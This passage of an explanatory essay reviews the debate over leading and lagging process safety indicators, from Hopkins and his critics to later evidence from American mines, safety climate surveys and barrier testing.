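Havtil itself has warned against reading too much into the results. In its booklet, it imagines a press conference announcing that RNNP's indicators have reached a record low, followed by headlines that the risk of a major accident is lower than ever. Past events are a guide to the future only if conditions stay much the same, and when Havtil wrote this, low oil prices were leading companies to cut staff and change their maintenance plans. Zhen and Vinnem also argue against relying on precursor data alone. They want separate indicators for the country and for each company, as the zoom effect would suggest.

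## The replies, Hopkins's answer and later evidence

The replies to Hopkins were short, with Hale's taking two pages of the journal and Kjellén's four. Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, divides the contributors into those who kept the distinction between leading and lagging indicators but disagreed about its meaning, and those who wanted to discuss something more important.

### Hale on what indicators are for

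Hale's reply, *Why safety performance indicators?*, began with the purpose of indicators. A company wants an indicator to show both how safe the company is and where and how to act. One figure may be good for the first purpose and bad for the second. The leak count at Texas City, for instance, showed that process safety was getting worse but not where to act. According to Bellamy and Sol's *A literature review on safety performance indicators* (2012), written for the Dutch government, Hale held that people can decide where to act only if they understand the causal links.

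This complicates Hopkins's ranking, which put failures in use at the top. Those failures may be the best evidence of how safe a plant is, but a list of overdue repairs may be more useful for deciding what to do next, since it shows which jobs need to be finished.

Hale also reported that when companies set intermediate indicators for managers, people reported more intermediate events, and that this seemed to help lower accident rates. The reports covered dangerous situations and how people had resolved them, and inspection rounds in which managers discussed good and bad practice with workers. Hale and his colleague Guldenmund found a similar result when they evaluated a Dutch personal safety programme in 2008. Five of its 17 companies significantly reduced their accidents over three years, and reports of dangerous situations rose at the successful companies. Those companies also had motivated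 coordinators and supportive directors, so it is hard to say how much the reporting contributed.

Still, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to reduce every failure count, because a count may rise when workers start reporting faults they used to ignore.

### Kjellén on predicting changes in risk

In *The safety measurement problem revisited*, Kjellén reserved the word "leading" for measures that predict changes in risk, whether they count activities or failures. If a refinery cuts its maintenance crew by a third, all the alarms still work that day, but the risk will probably rise as faults build up, so crew size is a leading indicator. A failed alarm test is a weaker candidate, because the alarm had already failed and the risk had already risen before the test. Kjellén's definition therefore offers a way to classify the type B measures, which the British guide had classified as both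 leading and lagging.

Nobody can observe the risk of a major accident directly. To find out whether crew size is a leading indicator, the refinery would have to wait to see whether something it can count, such as leaks, gets worse after the cut. Until somebody has checked, the claim that a measure is "leading" is only a hypothesis.

Kjellén also saw less difference between personal and process safety indicators than Hopkins did, if both are modelled as a hazard, a barrier and a target. For a roofer, the height is the hazard, the guardrail is the barrier and the roofer is the target. At Texas City, the hazard was flammable liquid, the barriers included the level alarm, and the targets included the people in the trailers. A company can measure whether either kind of barrier is sound.

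This is a fair point about how to design indicators, but it does not justify BP's use of injury rates. It does suggest Hopkins was too quick to call the labels less troublesome in personal safety. An inspector who finds a loose guardrail before anyone falls has found the same kind of ambiguous failure as a technician who finds a dead alarm.

### The other replies

Hudson and Dyreborg also kept the distinction. According to Bayramova, Edwards and colleagues (2024), Hudson interpreted it using the bowtie diagram, with leading indicators giving information from before the central event and lagging indicators describing its outcomes. On this interpretation, an alarm's failure to sound when operators need it is a leading indicator as long as nothing escapes, but under the British guide it would be a lagging one. Bayramova and colleagues add that the bowtie interpretation does not fit every indicator.

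Bellamy and Sol report that Hudson also wanted to know how threats to the barriers relate to the consequences. Dyreborg's reply, *The causal relation between lead and lag indicators*, discussed the same theme. Grote, another contributor, thought that predicting safety from any set of indicators requires sound knowledge of cause and effect. Mazri reports that Dyreborg, Hale and another contributor, Ericson, accepted that the same indicator can be leading or lagging depending on the context.

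In a reply titled *Leading? Lagging? Whatever!*, Wreathall traced the terms to economics, where a leading indicator should anticipate a turning point in the economy. Mazri uses this history to explain the confusion. Economists broadly agree that a turning point is a change of direction in a series of numbers, but safety specialists could mean an accident, a weakened barrier or a change in the organisation, depending on their model of safety.

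Woods focused on foresight rather than classification, and Zwetsloot focused on whether indicators help a company learn. Travers later drew a similar distinction between using indicators to learn and using them to set targets.

Mearns asked for evidence that a leading measure predicts a later outcome. Hopkins cared little about the labels "leading" and "lagging", but he needed such evidence too, because he had asserted in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that better results on the measures companies were already tracking "must enhance process safety".

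### Two readings in Hopkins's reply, and a third

Hopkins (2009) answered the contributors in the three-page *Reply to comments*. Mazri reports that Hopkins sorted the uses of "leading" and "lagging" into two conceptions, which he called relativist and absolutist.

The British guide uses the relativist conception, in which an indicator leads or lags relative to one control. Hopkins objected that the same indicator can then be leading in some circumstances and lagging in others. For example, the share of alarms that pass their tests is a lagging indicator for the maintenance programme because it measures the programme's results. It is also a leading indicator for the system that prevents overfilling, because that system depends on the alarms and the share gives early warning of problems.

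The absolutist conception uses the central event of a bowtie, normally a loss of containment, as a fixed boundary for the whole plant. Hopkins objected that neither theorists nor practitioners could agree where the left side of the bowtie ends and the right side begins. At Texas City, one engineer might put the central event at the moment liquid spilled out of the top of the tower, and another at the moment it shot out of the stack. The relief valves opened in between, so their opening would be a lagging indicator for the first engineer and a leading indicator for the second.

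Neither objection is decisive. A relative label can be consistent if everyone names the control first, and an industry can agree on which event is central. But head office cannot add up "lagging" figures from different controls if each figure is lagging only for its own control, and a boundary set by agreement does not show which controls are working.

Mazri argues that Hopkins missed another conception of leading indicators, the "holistic" one, which Mazri finds in Kjellén's reply and in a 2012 paper by Reiman and Pietikäinen. In this conception, a leading indicator tracks changes in an organisation that may make it more or less vulnerable, such as a cut in the maintenance crew or better training.

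Mazri then tests the distinction against the rules for a good classification. The members of a category should resemble one another and differ clearly from the members of other categories, and the categories together should cover everything. Mazri argues that sorting indicators by time alone fails because people disagree about what an indicator is supposed to come before or after, and even those who agree on that put the same indicator in different categories. Mazri concludes that a better classification would consider how people calculate each indicator, what model of safety they hold, and what they use the indicator for.

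Mazri wrongly names the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report as a target of Hopkins's criticism. Hopkins criticized the Baker report and cited the Board's only in support. The error doesn't affect Mazri's argument, which is persuasive about how the terms are used. It is less persuasive against classifying indicators by time at all, since a company that states its reference point can still sort indicators into those that come before it and those that come after. Mazri also doesn't use the three considerations to sort any indicators, so it is unclear whether they would produce fewer disputes.

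### Injuries and deaths in American mines

When the special issue appeared, there was little evidence of the kind Mearns wanted. A 2007 report by Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, which Bellamy and Sol quote, found suggestions that indicators improve safety but "no concrete evidence of this".

In the largest later test, *Lagging or leading?* (2020), Yorio, Haas and colleagues used reports that American mines must file with their federal regulator. They followed 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017 and tested whether the number of injuries or near misses at a mine in one year was associated with a fatal event there in the next. They adjusted for hours worked and counted any year with at least one death at a mine as one fatal event, so that a single disaster would not dominate the results. There were 413 such events.

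| Measure in the previous year | Total in the data | Odds ratio per extra case | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injuries | 1,010 | 1.13 | 0.83–1.54 |
| Injuries causing lost or restricted days | 60,735 | 1.02 | 1.01–1.03 |
| Other reportable injuries | 29,534 | 1.04 | 1.01–1.07 |
| Near misses | 13,754 | 1.03 | 1.01–1.05 |

An odds ratio of 1.04 means that each extra injury multiplied the odds of a fatal event in the following year by 1.04. The paper's averages imply roughly 180,000 mine-years, so a fatal event occurred in about 0.23% of them. For a mine at that average risk, ten extra reportable injuries would raise the risk to about 0.34%. That difference is useful to a regulator choosing where to send inspectors, but it gives the manager of one mine very little warning. The result for disabling injuries was not statistically significant, but these injuries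 were so few that the study could have missed an effect.

The association also ran the other way for near misses. In the year after a fatal event, a mine reported 67% more near misses. Yorio and colleagues suggest that a death makes people more aware of near misses and more willing to report them. Near misses, usually counted as a lagging measure, were therefore associated with later deaths and affected by earlier ones. Yorio and colleagues see this as a challenge to the strict division between leading and lagging indicators.

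An earlier study by Yorio and Moore, published in 2018, used an overlapping set of mines from 2000 to 2012. It also found an association between near misses and later fatal events, making near misses the only measure that was significant in both studies. Disabling injuries were significant in the 2018 study and less serious injuries were not, the reverse of the 2020 result.

In these data, a near miss is a serious event, such as a roof fall, an unplanned explosion or a failure of hoisting equipment, in which nobody was hurt. Such events are more like Hopkins's failures in use than like cuts and sprains. Some researchers call near misses leading indicators because there was no injury, while *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator* argues that each one is an unwanted outcome of a failed barrier, and that the industry undervalues lagging indicators. Both sides could accept the mining result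 without changing how they classify near misses.

### Why the mining study does not settle the matter

The study does not show that injury rates would have warned BP about Texas City. Nearly three quarters of the mines were stone quarries or sand and gravel pits, and 392 of the 413 fatal events killed one person. Most of the deaths it predicts are therefore unlike those in a refinery explosion. Bellamy's 2015 analysis of 23,000 serious incidents, which Yorio and colleagues cite, found that minor incidents reveal the causes of severe ones only within the same category of hazard. This finding supports Hopkins's separation of personal safety from process safety.

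The association could also come from lasting differences between mines. A badly run mine may have more injuries and more deaths every year, even if its deaths do not rise after a year with more injuries than usual. Kjellén's definition requires an indicator to show when the danger is rising, and in that case the injury count would only show which mines are dangerous. Yorio and colleagues do not claim that the injuries cause the later deaths, and they warn that mines may have under-reported.

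Yorio and colleagues cite studies of construction and aviation that found the opposite relationship, with fewer reported incidents accompanying more deaths. One explanation is that pressure to show low numbers leads people to hide risks, so the danger grows while the record looks good.

The evidence is mixed even for leaks, which Hopkins recommended counting. According to Bellamy and Sol, the Energy Institute, a professional body, concluded in 2005 that smaller losses of containment were not good predictors of larger ones. If so, a refinery could reduce its small leaks without much reducing its risk of a large release. Small leaks would still be worth preventing, but their number would be weaker evidence about major accidents than Hopkins supposed.

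### Surveys of process safety climate

A study closer to the original debate, *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010), examined process safety climate, which means employees' perceptions of their company's process safety policies, procedures and practices. The researchers surveyed workers at a multinational manufacturer in 2007 and matched the answers of 7,728 employees at 62 sites to each site's process incidents in the year before and the year after the survey. Some of the survey's 12 statements came from the questionnaire that the Baker panel had used at BP.

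Sites where employees reported good routine housekeeping had fewer small fires in the following year (a correlation of −0.44) and fewer moderately serious environmental incidents (−0.42). Sites where people said problems were promptly corrected also had fewer of both. Responses to two statements that sound more directly relevant, one about operators' power to shut down equipment and the other about managers' attention to process safety in audits, had almost no relationship with any type of incident.

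Payne and colleagues calculated 288 correlations, of which 15 were statistically significant at the 5% level. If all the statements were unrelated to incidents, about 14 correlations would be significant by chance. The evidence is stronger than that comparison suggests, because 14 of the 15 involve two statements, housekeeping and prompt correction, and several of the correlations pass a stricter test. But it is weak support for using the whole survey as a warning system.

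The correlations with past and future incidents were about equally strong, and Payne and colleagues concluded that climate is both a leading and a lagging indicator. A simpler possibility is that tidy sites had fewer incidents in both years because they were always better run. To find out whether climate gives warning of change, researchers would have to measure it repeatedly and see whether it declines before incidents rise.

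The worst incidents, which included property damage above $150,000, were too rare to analyse, so the study leaves out the accidents that matter most. Their rarity is also why Hopkins told companies to look for something more frequent.

Yorio and colleagues describe a similar study from 2011, in which Kongsvik, Johnsen and Sklet surveyed 2,188 workers on 28 offshore installations. Safety climate predicted incidents over the next 12 months, and incidents in the previous 12 months predicted safety climate. Bellamy and Sol cite Norwegian research by Vinnem and colleagues in which safety climate explained up to a fifth of the variation between installations in hydrocarbon leaks.

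A questionnaire can also fail to distinguish good companies from bad ones. When the Health and Safety Laboratory tried out a survey for the process industries, the results made all the companies look good, even on maintenance, a well-known weak point at hazardous sites. The researchers believed that some of the companies performed poorly.

### Testing the controls themselves

Hopkins wanted indicators of how well controls work, so the most relevant evidence would show whether such indicators predict accidents. The Norwegian research is discouraging because the barriers' performance in tests did not correlate significantly with hydrocarbon leaks.

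The result is less damaging than it looks because the barriers included emergency shutdown valves and fire detectors, which mostly limit the harm after gas has escaped. An installation with broken fire detectors won't necessarily have more leaks, but a leak there is more likely to end in disaster. Pressure safety valves can prevent a release, so a link with leaks is more plausible for them. A fair test would compare each barrier with the event it is meant to prevent or limit.

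The British guide's pairing of indicators makes such a comparison easier. Mazri credits it with shortening the path between the leading and the lagging measure. A company can check whether alarms that technicians test on time fail less often when operators need them, rather than having to show that prompt maintenance prevents explosions, which could take centuries of data from one site.

The numbers may still be too small to show a real change. In the invented plant with 200 alarms, failures in use fell from three to one. The standard error of that difference is √(3 + 1), or 2, so the fall could easily be due to chance. If 20 such plants pooled their figures and the total fell from 60 to 20, chance would be very unlikely to explain the fall. Failed tests are more common than failures in use, so a single plant could learn more from them, provided its technicians test equally thoroughly each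 year.

Mazri would extend the idea beyond single controls by pairing any effort with an intermediate result. For example, a company that trains workers to recognize process safety incidents could check whether they report more of them. This is close to what Hale described. An increase would show that the training had changed behaviour, though not that it had prevented an accident.

Pairing cannot remove another problem with prediction. If managers respond to a bad indicator by fixing the fault, the accident it warned of may never happen. The better they respond, the weaker the correlation between the indicator and later accidents will be. Yorio and colleagues summarize a five-year study of one construction project in which safety activities such as audits and short safety meetings predicted injury rates, and injury rates also predicted how often those activities took place. Researchers who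 do not record how managers responded to an indicator could mistake a useful warning for a useless one.

Mazri points out that pairing also leaves out the interactions between controls. Suppose a tank has two high-level alarms, each of which is not working 4% of the time. If they fail independently, neither will be working 0.16% of the time. But if a quarter of each alarm's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a faulty power supply, neither will be working about 1.1% of the time, nearly seven times as often. The indicators for the individual alarms would read 4% in either case.

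One control can also overload another by working properly. At Texas City, the relief valves opened under pressure, as intended, and sent the liquid to a drum that could not hold it. An indicator that covered only the valves would have recorded their opening as a success.
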